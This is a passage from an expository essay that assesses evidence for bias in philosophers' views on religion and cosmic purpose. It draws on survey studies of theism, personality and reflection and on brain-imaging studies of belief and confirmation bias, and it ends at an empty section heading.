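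### Do philosophers rely on arguments instead?

Some philosophers deny that intuitions matter much in their work. When they say that flipping the switch is permissible, they usually give reasons, which a reader can assess without trusting anyone's intuition. If these philosophers are right, even a large order effect would do limited harm.

The effect on judgements about the doctrine of double effect failed to replicate, which supports this reply because it leaves less evidence that a biased judgement about a case spreads to a principle. The reply is also more convincing for some arguments than for others. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers often have to rely on intuition to decide whether the premises are plausible. For example, an objectivist can argue that counting hairs adds no meaning to a life because it benefits nobody, but we then have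 to judge whether a meaningful activity must benefit someone. Besides, about half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured intuition-based methods.

### From ethics to questions about purpose

All these experiments concerned moral dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, Egler and Ross (2018) argue that philosophical inquiry involves several practices and that the expertise defence can be partly right. Philosophers might be experts in one area but not another, so a result in ethics is only indirect evidence about the rest of philosophy.

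These experiments are probably most relevant to meaning in life. The experience machine and the man with 3,732 hairs are also invented cases about what is valuable, and philosophers judge them in a similar way to the cases in the experiments. Their judgements may therefore depend on which case they read first, or on whether they imagine themselves or a stranger in the machine. Students' answers to such questions do vary, but nobody has run the same experiments on philosophers who specialise in meaning in life.

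Arguments about cosmic purpose are further removed from these cases, because they depend less on dilemmas and more on how plausible a general claim seems, for instance that a universe suited to life needs an explanation. Order or wording might affect such judgements less than judgements about boxcars. But the effect might also be larger, because a careful reader can compare the numbers in the disease case and usually has no such check on a claim about the whole universe.

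## How religious belief and personality relate to philosophers' views

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 72.3% of philosophers who specialise in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.7% of philosophers in other fields. If God exists, the universe probably has a purpose, so it matters whether the specialists know something their colleagues don't, or whether bias has affected one group or the other.

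### Why so many philosophers of religion believe in God

The simplest explanation is that religious people are more likely to take up philosophy of religion. Atheists may lose interest in a question they think they have answered, and religious universities may prefer to hire believers. About 15% of philosophers in the survey were theists, and the figures imply that roughly a quarter of the theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else. If selection explains the whole difference, most specialists should have been believers before they began, and their work should not have changed their views much.

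Alternatively, the arguments for God may be better than most philosophers realise. If so, philosophers who study them closely should tend to move towards theism, including those who began as atheists. Atheists who know the arguments well should also rate them more highly than other atheists do.

Finally, philosophers of religion may judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. Theists and atheists would then disagree about an argument even if they understood it equally well. Philosophers outside the field could also be biased. In a department full of atheists, they may dismiss theism without reading much about it. Bias could therefore have lowered the share of theists outside the field (11.7%) as easily as it could have raised the share within it (72.3%).

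In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed since. De Cruz concludes that upbringing, personal experience and similar factors influence these philosophers' views. The influence may be larger than they reported, because people can't report influences they haven't noticed and may play down those that make them look irrational. But an upbringing that leads someone to study religion need not distort how they judge the arguments.

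### How theists and atheists rate the arguments

De Cruz and Johan De Smedt studied how philosophers rated 16 arguments for and against theism. Theists rated the arguments for God more highly than atheists did, and the arguments against less highly. This is what we would expect if both groups were biased towards their own conclusions.

We would also expect philosophers' religious beliefs to match their ratings of arguments about God if the philosophers were not biased. Someone who finds the arguments for God convincing has a good reason to become a theist, so the ratings may have led to the beliefs rather than the reverse. Tobia raises another problem in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?*, a response to De Cruz's earlier report of such ratings. Participants saw only the name of each argument, such as "the argument from evil". A theist and an atheist who read the same name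 may have recalled different versions of the argument, and each may have rated their own version fairly.

Tobia therefore wrote out two arguments in full, both about a being with "maximal greatness", which by definition exists necessarily and is necessarily all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Such a being exists either in every possible world or in none. The argument for God starts from the premise that such a being could exist, and concludes that it does. The argument against God starts from the premise that such a being could fail to exist, and concludes that it doesn't exist. Both also use the premise that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Both arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the two premises about possibility can't both be true.

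The participants were 64 readers of a blog about philosophy of religion, all with a background in philosophy or theology. They judged both arguments in random order.

| | Theists (68%) | Agnostics (16%) | Atheists (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the argument for God minus strength of the argument against (each rated 1–10) | +2.43 | +0.43 | −1.20 |
| Difference between the shares calling each argument valid | 23 points | 10 points | 10 points |

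The atheists' average comes from only about ten people, whose answers varied so much that the true average could easily be zero. The theists' preference is much clearer, and it remained after Tobia controlled for education and specialism.

But the strength ratings are poor evidence of bias. Anyone who thinks that God necessarily exists must reject the opposing argument's premise that there could have been no God. Atheists who accept the definition and the shared assumption must likewise reject the premise that there could be such a being. Consistent people on both sides would therefore rate the argument for their own view as stronger.

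The judgements of validity are more informative, because an argument can be valid whether or not its premises are true. Among theists, 88% called the argument for God valid and 65% called the argument against God valid (p = 0.02). However, the argument against God is slightly harder to follow. The argument for God applies the shared assumption directly, but to check the argument against God, a reader has to notice that if such a being were possible, it would exist in every possible world, which contradicts the premise that some possible world lacks it. Some theists may have missed this step for reasons unrelated to religion.

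Tobia replies that objections of this kind do not explain why theists and atheists would differ. However, we don't know that they differ on validity. The gap was larger among theists than among the others, but Tobia reported no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. With about ten atheists and ten agnostics, the experiment could hardly have settled that.

### The charge of partisanship

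In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Draper and Nichols (2013) say their field is too partisan, too polemical, too narrow and too willing to judge philosophy by religious standards. For example, editors who want a balanced book invite both theists and non-theists, and assume they know which side each will take on the topic. Yet a theist could consistently say that horrendous suffering is strong evidence against God, but that there is even stronger evidence for God. Draper and Nichols say philosophers almost never make such admissions. They don't try to prove that these faults exist, because they expect readers who know the field to recognise them.

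They blame unconscious biases and group loyalty. A philosopher at a religious university who stops believing in God may lose a job, a spouse, a circle of friends and a weekly routine of worship, while a metaphysician who gives up a theory about how objects persist through time does not usually lose a job or a spouse.

Most of the evidence Draper and Nichols cite concerns people who aren't philosophers. In one study, by Taber and Lodge, politically knowledgeable people chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Draper and Nichols infer that philosophers' sophistication probably won't protect them from bias and may make them more biased. That inference is weaker than it looked in 2013, since larger studies have found no more political bias in numerate people than in others.

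Draper and Nichols's examples from philosophy are more persuasive. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that we can't know what reasons God might have for allowing suffering. Some of them also argue that we should expect God to create order, intelligence or free will, which assumes that we know something about God's reasons. Draper and Nichols think that most of these philosophers haven't noticed the tension. An atheist has the same problem if they are sure that God would prevent suffering but dismiss arguments from design because nobody can say what God would want. A double standard like this is better evidence of bias than disagreement alone, because a person's other beliefs can't easily justify it.

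Draper and Nichols also imagine a philosopher who spends a career only building arguments for God and looking for flaws in arguments against. Everything this philosopher says might be reasonable in itself. They think the philosopher should still have little confidence in the conclusion, because this method would have produced a strong-looking case whether or not God exists. The same goes for someone who works only on the atheist side. They recommend that philosophers put serious effort into building good arguments against their own beliefs.

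One objection is that if Draper and Nichols are right, their own paper is probably biased too. They reply that they are defending a claim about their field, not their religious beliefs, and that this claim doesn't imply that any particular view is false. They also decline to say that non-religious philosophers do better, because they don't have the data. In the paper, they set aside the question of whether the biases take away the justification for philosophers' religious beliefs. On a personal website, Nichols says that they do for many philosophers, calling the biases "defeaters" for those beliefs.

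### Do different priors explain the disagreement?

Almeida and Thurow, in *Epistemic Partisanship*, reply that theists ought to be less moved than atheists by evidence against God. Suppose that we are certain to see apparently pointless suffering if there is no God, and less likely to see it if there is one. The effect of seeing it depends on the prior:

| Probability of God beforehand | Afterwards, if a world with God has a 50% chance of such suffering | Afterwards, if the chance is 30% |
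|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% |
| 95% | 90% | 85% |

Someone who was barely a theist should stop being one, while a committed theist should become slightly less confident, a small change that an observer might mistake for stubbornness. Almeida and Thurow conclude that such differences are not a sign of partisanship.

They somewhat understate how much committed theists should lower their confidence. For the 30% case, they say that priors of 90% to 95% lead to about 85%, but only the 95% prior does. Someone who starts at 90% should fall to 73%.

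A more serious problem is that the evidence has the same strength for everyone in the table. In the 50% case, it halves the odds that God exists, whatever the prior. So a theist who stays at 82% should still agree with an atheist that the suffering favours atheism by two to one. Differing priors explain why the two reach different conclusions, but not why they would disagree about how strong the evidence is. That disagreement may instead come from different views of what God would allow, as Almeida and Thurow also suggest.

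Small effects also add up. If a theist is 90% confident that God exists and encounters four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds, their confidence should fall to 36%. If they dismiss each piece as insignificant, it will stay at 90%. An atheist who dismisses four arguments for God one at a time makes the same mistake.

The reply is a good defence of theists who hear the argument from evil and remain theists, and it fits Tobia's strength ratings. It does not answer the charges of double standards or one-sided research, and it takes the priors as given, although they might come from wishful thinking or upbringing.

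### The case of Thomas Reid

We can't tell from averages whether a wish shaped a particular philosopher's work. Nichols argues in *Systematic Cognitive Bias in the History of Philosophy and its Cultural Transmission* that one did shape the work of Thomas Reid (1710–96), the founder of the Scottish "common sense" school. Reid was an able philosopher who succeeded Adam Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow in 1764, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018). Nichols and Oppy note in *Thomas Reid* that he had also studied for a divinity degree.

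Nichols claims that Reid reasoned worst when science threatened his core Christian beliefs, especially those about the immaterial soul and supernatural agents acting in the material world. Nichols thinks that on these subjects Reid examined unwelcome evidence too harshly, attended to it selectively and fell into fallacies. Joseph Priestley, one of Reid's opponents, thought the mind was material. Both men said they were following Newton's method, but Reid never made clear how it supported an immaterial soul.

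Texts can show that someone reasoned badly, and sometimes that they reasoned worse about one subject than another. This difference matters because if a philosopher is careless about everything, we don't need a special motive to explain their mistakes. If Reid made the same mistakes in private notes as in print, he was probably not just saying what his readers or his university wanted to hear.

Inferring Reid's motive from his mistakes is much harder. He may have wanted the soul to be immaterial, or he may have been so confident that it was that he expected arguments against it to contain errors. The soul is also a harder subject than many others he wrote about, and a philosopher with no religious commitments might have reasoned badly about it too. Comparing Reid with Priestley, who faced the same questions but held the opposite opinion, would help. Historians could also judge passages without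 knowing which conclusion the writer favoured, because a scholar who expects to find bias may pick out the passages that show it, which would be another case of selective attention.

It is plausible, but not proven, that Reid was biased. The possibility is still a useful warning, because neither his training nor his reputation would have ruled out bias.

### Temperament and philosophical views

In 1907, the psychologist and philosopher William James suggested that temperament biases philosophers more strongly than their stated reasons do. He contrasted "tender-minded" thinkers, who tend to be religious and optimistic and to believe in free will, with "tough-minded" ones, who tend to be irreligious, pessimistic and fatalistic.

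The best-known evidence linking personality to philosophers' views concerns free will. Compatibilists think people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely found that extraverted philosophy students were more likely to give compatibilist answers about certain cases, and they have reported that extraversion also predicts such answers among philosophical experts. How outgoing someone is has no obvious bearing on whether a determined action can be free, so if extraversion does cause people to give these answers, its influence is a bias.

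In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson looked for such links across philosophy. They gave 314 professional philosophers, mostly professors, the 30 questions from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, along with questionnaires about personality, mental health, life experiences and many other topics. The PhilPapers questions included one about God but none about the meaning of life.

The 30 questions covered 70 possible views. If a trait were unrelated to all of them, we would still expect three or four correlations to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Yaden and Anderson therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a correlation counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0007.

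After this correction, none of the five main personality traits was linked to any view. Some other traits and experiences were:

| Trait or experience | View | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A religious experience that changed one's life | Theism | 0.63 |
| Being further to the political right | Theism | 0.32 |
| A sense of being closely connected to everything | Theism | 0.22 |
| Interest in numerical information | Physicalism | 0.20 |
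| Depression and anxiety | No free will | 0.21 |
| Satisfaction with life | No free will | −0.24 |

This counts against James's view that temperament is the strongest influence on philosophers, as Yaden and Anderson conclude, but it doesn't rule out a small influence. In a sample of 314, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to survive the correction, so the study would detect a true correlation of 0.12 only about one time in ten. Yaden and Anderson found a correlation of 0.12 between theism and agreeableness, a link they had predicted and which passes the ordinary threshold (p = 0.038). Even if the link is real, agreeableness and theism share only about 1% of their variation.

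Yaden and Anderson's results don't contradict the findings on extraversion either. They asked whether philosophers accept compatibilism, while Feltz and Cokely asked for judgements about particular cases. Extraversion might affect someone's reaction to a case without changing the theory they defend in print. Yaden and Anderson also measured each personality trait with only two questions, which makes a weak link harder to detect.

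Some of the links that remained significant after correction may still be due to chance. The correction allowed for 70 tests per trait, but there were about 40 traits and background factors, so we would expect about two false positives overall. The correlation of 0.63 is far too strong to be one of them.

### Which comes first?

The link between religious experience and theism is also hard to interpret, because part of the correlation comes from the wording of the question. An atheist who has an overwhelming experience on a mountain is unlikely to call it religious. Answers to the question about feeling connected to everything, which did not mention religion, had a correlation of only 0.22 with theism.

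A link between feelings of unity and belief in God could arise in several ways. A feeling of unity might lead someone to believe in God. Belief in God might lead someone to seek out such feelings, or to remember them as more important than they seemed at the time. A religious childhood could encourage both. Yaden and Anderson make the same point about free will. Depression might make people feel that they have no control over their lives, or believing that nobody has free will might be depressing.

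Psychedelic use was associated with rejecting objective moral and aesthetic value in this survey, whereas in other surveys it seemed to make people more inclined to find minds everywhere. Again, we can't tell whether the psychedelic use or the views came first.

### Reflection and belief in God

Several studies of the public have found that people who give quick, intuitive answers to puzzles are more likely to believe in God. Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, tested whether this holds when the sample includes philosophers. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. For example, Ann's father has five daughters, and four of them are called Lala, Lele, Lili and Lolo. What is the fifth called? Many people think of "Lulu" before they notice that the fifth daughter is Ann.

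Byrd's two studies included 1,299 people, slightly fewer than half of whom had a PhD in philosophy or were studying for one. In the first, 594 people answered three well-known puzzles, and the correlation between giving tempting wrong answers and theism was only 0.09. In the second, 705 people answered 14 less familiar puzzles, and the correlation was 0.35.

Mixing philosophers with other people creates a risk of confounding, which happens when a third factor influences both things being compared. Imagine that 80 of 100 philosophers solve a puzzle, compared with 40 of 100 other people, and that 20 of the philosophers and 60 of the others are theists. Suppose also that within each group, solvers and non-solvers are equally likely to be theists. In the combined sample, 33% of solvers are theists, compared with 50% of non-solvers, although solving the puzzle has nothing to do with belief.

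Byrd therefore controlled for philosophical training, personality, age, gender, numerical ability, logical ability and open-mindedness. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared, but the link with theism remained. Byrd's analysis treated tempting wrong answers and correct answers as separate predictors, though almost every answer was one or the other. The coefficient for wrong answers was 0.43, which looks larger than the original correlation. But the coefficient for correct answers was 0.25 in the same direction, so the two partly cancel when a correct answer replaces a tempting one. Someone who made three such replacements would be about 0.2 standard deviations less inclined to theism, compared with about 0.35 without the controls.

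People who said they were willing to revise their beliefs were also less likely to be theists, even after the adjustments. A philosophy PhD made almost no difference. Agreeable people were more likely to be theists, as in Yaden and Anderson's survey, though the link was again very weak.

Yaden and Anderson studied only professional philosophers and found no relationship between scores on a three-puzzle test and a group of views that includes theism. Philosophers averaged well over two out of three on these puzzles in Byrd's first study, so such a short test can't distinguish well between them, and some already know the answers. Reflection may also be associated with atheism among the public but hardly at all among philosophers, who have all spent years thinking about arguments.

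Nobody has established that reflection causes people to give up belief in God. Byrd did not adjust for religious upbringing, for instance, and earlier researchers found that the link varies between countries. The direct test would be to make some people more reflective and see whether their beliefs change, but Byrd notes that researchers have found this harder to do than early studies suggested. A lifelong habit of reflection might still change people's beliefs too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

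## What brain studies show about resistance to evidence

Suppose two people read a good argument against their view of cosmic purpose and neither changes their mind. One may have hardly taken the argument in, while the other understood it but gave it too little weight. They would give the same answer on a questionnaire, but their brain measurements might differ. Neuroscientists have looked for such differences, though mostly using political statements and simple pictures.

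### What fMRI and MEG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the supply of oxygen across the brain, which changes where neurons become more active. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains that researchers usually compare two conditions, such as reading religious and ordinary statements, and look for where the oxygen supply differs. A typical scan divides the brain into blocks about 3 millimetres across and measures all of them every two seconds. Each block contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the blood supply takes several seconds to respond, so fMRI cannot follow a thought as it develops.

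Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce outside the head. It can take more than a thousand measurements a second, which is fast enough to separate the responses to pictures shown a fraction of a second apart. It is worse at locating activity, because researchers have to calculate where in the brain the signals came from, and different patterns of activity can produce similar readings.

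### Belief in God and belief in eagles

In *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, Harris, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) used fMRI to scan 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers as they judged statements true or false. Some statements were religious, such as "The Biblical God really exists", and others were ordinary, such as "Eagles really exist". Because the groups disagreed about the religious statements but agreed about the ordinary ones, the researchers could separate the act of believing from what people believed.

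In both groups, the signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead, was stronger when people judged a statement true than when they judged it false. This happened with both religious and ordinary statements. Harris and colleagues conclude that the difference between belief and disbelief does not depend on the topic.

The subject of the statements did affect activity in other brain regions. Religious statements produced more activity in areas that researchers have linked to emotion, reward and conflict between possible responses, while ordinary statements produced more in areas linked to memory. Christians and nonbelievers both took longer to respond to the religious statements (4.0 seconds against 3.7). Harris and colleagues suggest that both groups felt more uncertain about them.

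Even if accepting "God exists" and accepting "eagles exist" look similar in a scan, the two beliefs may not be equally well supported. The study also had too few people to rule out modest differences between Christians and nonbelievers. Harris and colleagues excluded seven people whose answers did not fit their group, including a supposed nonbeliever who agreed with 43% of the Christian statements, so the results apply only to people with firm views.

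Of these studies, Howlett and Paulus's *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs* (2015) comes closest to questions of purpose. They scanned 14 adults aged 20 to 26 who judged 28 testable statements, such as "Hamsters are more common as pets than Turtles", and 28 untestable ones, including "Life has no meaning", "Everything happens for a reason" and "I believe that there is a purpose in life".

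Unlike Harris and colleagues, they found no region that was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected it. This may be because the answer options were different, with four choices from "Definitely" to "Not at all", or it could be because of small samples. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (2025), a study of 27 people, found no significant extra activity for belief in statements about other people, and the researchers thought their sample was probably too small.

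Howlett and Paulus found that the insula, a region folded deep inside each side of the brain, was more active when people were certain about an untestable statement and less active when they were certain about a testable one. The insula helps to process sensations from inside the body, so they suggest that certainty without evidence may involve a "gut feeling". If so, this applies as much to someone certain that life has no meaning as to someone certain it has a purpose. But Howlett and Paulus analysed all the untestable statements together, including ones about love and reincarnation, so they had no separate result for purpose.

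### Counterarguments in the scanner

Unlike these two studies, *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* (Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris, 2016) gave people evidence against their beliefs. Kaplan and his colleagues recruited 40 committed liberals in Los Angeles and chose eight political and eight non-political statements that each person strongly believed. One political statement was "Abortion should be legal", and one non-political one was "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". During the scan, participants read five counterarguments to each statement, then rated their belief again from 1 to 7.

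| Average fall in belief (points) | Straight after the counterarguments | About seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Political statements | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Non-political statements | 1.28 | 0.75 |

Political beliefs moved much less, but this doesn't measure bias, because Kaplan and colleagues deliberately included exaggerations and falsehoods among the counterarguments. One was that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it actually had fewer. Anyone who knew this claim was false was right to ignore it. People who follow politics closely may have spotted more of the false political claims, and may also have had more replies ready. Participants who found the counterarguments more credible changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.49), as we would expect if they were weighing the arguments sensibly.

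While reading the political counterarguments, participants showed more activity in the default mode network, a group of brain regions that tends to be active when people rest, remember things or think about themselves. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about who they are and drawing on memories that could help them reply. Daydreaming is a less likely explanation, because participants took slightly longer to report that they had understood the political counterarguments than the non-political ones.

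People who changed their minds less about the non-political statements had more activity in the amygdala (a correlation of 0.36) and in one part of the insula (0.35). Kaplan and colleagues see this as support for the idea that emotion helps people resist evidence. They suggest that these regions might respond to a threat to a deeply held belief much as they do to physical danger.

The support is weak. Neither region was active on average while people read the counterarguments, and neither responded differently to the political ones. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for each correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.6. The correlations imply p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues tested the amygdala and three parts of the insula, so a Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.0125, and neither correlation would be significant.

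### Does an active insula mean that someone feels threatened?

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, notes that these inferences are not deductively valid but can still provide some information. They are more informative when the region is more selective for the process, because selectivity determines the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

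Suppose there is a 30% chance that a participant feels threatened, and that the insula is active in 80% of people who feel threatened. If it is also active in 40% of people who don't, seeing it active should raise our estimate only to 46%. If it is active in only 5% of people who don't, our estimate should rise to 87%.

The insula and the amygdala are each active during many different mental processes. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists sent a letter to The New York Times objecting to an article that treated insula activity as a sign that people love their iPhones. They wrote that this activity "could reflect one or more of several psychological processes". *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) notes that pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

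The insula may also be involved in changing one's mind. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), which used recordings from inside the brains of people with epilepsy, concluded that the insula continues to gather evidence after a person has decided what they saw. Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked 34 people which of two circles was larger, then showed them the same circles and asked again. The front part of the insula was more active when people switched their answer than when they kept it. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, it was more active in people who resisted persuasion. The results are compatible, because Kaplan and colleagues compared different people, while Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda compared choices by the same people. But together, the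 findings make it hard to treat insula activity as a sign that someone is defending a belief.

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that reverse inference is a problem for their study. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also responds when people judge value, think about themselves or plan for the future, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) raises a similar objection to brain studies of moral judgement, in which researchers used activity in particular brain regions as evidence that emotion or deliberate reasoning produced people's answers.

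Some of these correlations shrink or disappear in larger samples, which give more precise estimates. Earlier researchers had reported that political conservatives tend to have a larger amygdala and a smaller anterior cingulate cortex. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, tested this in 928 Dutch people and found a small link with the amygdala but no consistent link with the anterior cingulate cortex.

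Even a very large sample does not show what causes what. *Advances in brain and religion studies* (McNamara and Grafman, 2024) describes a study of about 40,000 people in Britain. Those who regularly attended religious groups had different brain connections from those who went to sports or social clubs. Attending might change the brain, or people whose brains already differ might be more likely to attend. The amygdala result is uncertain in the same way. Activity there might make people resist an argument, or, as Kaplan and colleagues also mention, it might occur because people have already judged the argument untrustworthy.

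### Confidence and contrary evidence

Political arguments involve people's loyalties, knowledge and wishes. To study confirmation bias without these influences, researchers use judgements that people have little reason to care about.

Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, showed people a cloud of dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw a second cloud and answered again. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had been wrong the first time received evidence of their mistake.

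In one of their three experiments, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people with MEG. They trained a computer program to predict each person's choice from brain activity during the first cloud, then applied it to the second. This gave a running measure of which answer the brain activity pointed to. After a confident answer, the measure moved towards the true direction if the second cloud confirmed that answer, but hardly moved if the second cloud contradicted it. This difference was smaller after a less confident answer.

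One weakness is that contrary evidence appeared only after mistakes. A person who confidently misperceived the first cloud may have been likely to misperceive the second in the same way, even without any bias towards their earlier answer.

In the experiment with circles, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda also found that people changed their minds less often when they were confident, switching on 12.0% of trials after a high-confidence answer and 20.5% after a low-confidence one. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the comparison and for whether the first answer was right. Switching less often when confident could still be reasonable, since people may have been more confident when they had seen the circles more clearly.

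In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who had judged the average colour of eight shapes. When these people rated their confidence, they gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice. So even in simple tasks, whether people favour evidence for or against their choice seems to depend on what they have to judge and when.

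### Registering evidence without using it

Rollwage and colleagues could show that contrary evidence had little effect on a developing decision, but not where it was lost. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, designed a task to find out. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant saw six small discs, one after another, for a tenth of a second each. Their positions were scattered around a hidden average, to the left or right of a reference line.
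2. The participant pressed a button to indicate whether the hidden average was to the left or the right.
3. Six more discs appeared, scattered around the same average.
4. The participant used a joystick to mark where they thought the average was.

An ideal observer would give all 12 discs equal weight. Pressing the button should make no difference, because the choice adds no information to what the participant already had from the first six discs. But the seventh and eighth discs influenced the final estimate more when they appeared on the side the participant had chosen. The researchers found no such effect for the last four.

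The brain might register contrary discs less precisely, or it might register them just as well but use them less. Either would produce the same biased answers, so the researchers needed to measure what happened in the participant's brain between seeing the discs and answering.

They did this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) × log₂ [ p(s,r) ÷ (p(s) × p(r)) ]

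Here *s* is the position of a disc, *r* is the brain's response to it, and p(s,r) is how often the two occur together. If the response is unrelated to the position, the result is zero. Suppose half the discs appear on the left, and a certain response follows 75% of left-hand discs and 25% of right-hand ones. The response then carries about 0.19 bits of information about which side the disc is on, where 1 bit would identify the side perfectly.

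A second measure, intersection information, estimates how much of the information about a disc in the brain response also went into the participant's final estimate. The two explanations make different predictions:

| For contrary discs, compared with others | If the brain registers them less well | If the brain uses them less | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the final estimate | Lower | Lower | Lower |
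| Information about the disc in parietal cortex | Lower | Equal | No significant difference |
| Share of that information used in the estimate | No clear prediction | Lower | See below |

Intersection information was significantly lower for contrary discs. The parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the head, held about as much information about these discs as about the others, so a smaller share of that information must have reached the final estimate. Participants with a larger difference in intersection information also tended to give more biased answers, although that comparison included only 29 people.

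The evidence that the brain registered both kinds of disc equally well is weaker than the evidence that it used them differently. The data from after participants had made a choice were only about 2.8 times as probable if the brain registered both kinds equally well as if it did not. Park and colleagues also averaged their measures over separate components of the brain signal, so they could have missed a difference in how the components combined.

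In a control condition, participants saw a cue that indicated the correct side 75% of the time, instead of choosing a side themselves. This produced a similar but weaker bias, so making the choice oneself may strengthen the effect. But everyone completed the cue sessions first, and practice or tiredness could also have contributed to the difference.

The distinction matters for whether people can correct the bias. A doctor who overlooked a test result may find it by checking the patient's file again, but only if the laboratory recorded it. Park and colleagues argue that people could similarly learn to make better use of contrary evidence, perhaps with the right incentives, but they did not test this. Information in the parietal cortex also does not show that participants were aware of having seen a contrary disc.

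### From discs to arguments about purpose

Nobody has shown that the brain registers the strength of an argument the way it registers the position of a disc. A disc's position is a single number, and the brain's response to it peaks after about 150 milliseconds. An argument about cosmic purpose can take minutes to read, and understanding it depends on language, memory and what the reader already believes.

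The simple tasks suggest that confirmation bias can arise without any wish for a particular answer, since people have no reason to hope that a disc is on the left. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about motivated reasoning. The tasks also test only how people use evidence they have already seen, whereas someone with a view about purpose can avoid contrary evidence by not reading it. According to the associative-learning account, people see purpose in random events because of an even earlier error, in how surprising they find those events.

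In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs that people might care about more, though they did not scan anyone's brain. They gave 99 people false feedback on how well they could estimate things such as the heights of buildings, then reversed the feedback in a second session up to a day later. Participants were slow to revise even these recently formed beliefs, although they had feedback to learn from, which people do not get about cosmic purpose.

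If the finding about discs extends to arguments, a philosopher could explain an opponent's case perfectly and still give it too little weight. None of these brain studies tested that. Howlett and Paulus asked about purpose, but their participants were young adults not chosen for expertise, and nobody tried to change their minds. Park and colleagues could identify the bias because they knew how much each disc should count. Researchers don't know how much an argument about why the universe exists should count, so scanning philosophers or theologians would not be enough to test whether they have the same bias.

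## How to test for bias when no answer can be checked

Researchers can test judgements about cosmic purpose for bias by changing something that should make no difference and checking whether the answers change. Similarly, if a bathroom scale shows 70 kg by the window and 73 kg by the door, we know it is faulty without knowing anyone's true weight. However, this test would miss a bias that affected every answer equally, just as it would miss a scale that always added 3 kg.

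### Changing something irrelevant

The order experiments on philosophers used the simplest design. Researchers choose a feature that cannot affect which answer is true, such as order, and randomly assign people to versions that differ in that feature. The design shows whether something irrelevant affects people's answers, but not which group is nearer the truth. It also misses any bias that both groups share, such as a universal fear of death.

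Comparisons between existing groups are harder to interpret, because people in two cultures who disagree about whether someone "knows" something may just understand the word differently. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, notes that this explanation is implausible for order effects. People do not acquire a different concept of knowledge by reading two cases in reverse order.

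Rezkalla (2025), in *Experimenting with philosophy of religion*, describes a study in which participants judged whether the suffering of a fawn dying in a forest was gratuitous, meaning that it served no greater good. The philosopher William Rowe had argued that it was. People with experience of hunting and butchering agreed with him less. They may understand animal suffering better than other people, or they may have become used to it, and we cannot tell which from this comparison. Adding pictures of the animal made no difference. An effect would have suggested bias, since a picture adds almost nothing to the facts. Adding context did affect the answers, but this may have been reasonable because context can provide relevant information.

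### Swapping the conclusion

Researchers can also keep an argument's form and change only its conclusion. Here is an invented pair:

- Every universe that contains mathematics has a purpose. Ours contains mathematics. So ours has a purpose.
- Every universe that contains mathematics lacks a purpose. Ours contains mathematics. So ours lacks a purpose.

Both arguments are valid, whatever we think of their premises. If believers in a cosmic purpose call the first one valid more often than the second, and disbelievers do the reverse, their opinion of the conclusion is affecting their judgement of validity, to which it is irrelevant. Researchers need both groups because "lacks" may be harder to reason with than "has". Tobia's matched arguments about God had a similar problem, because one took an extra step to check.

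The design is less useful for ratings of how convincing an argument is because, as with Tobia's strength ratings, consistent people will give higher ratings to arguments for their own side. Asking only about validity avoids this problem, but philosophers disagree more about premises than about validity. Someone could judge validity perfectly and still accept or reject premises according to the conclusions they support.

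### Asking for standards first

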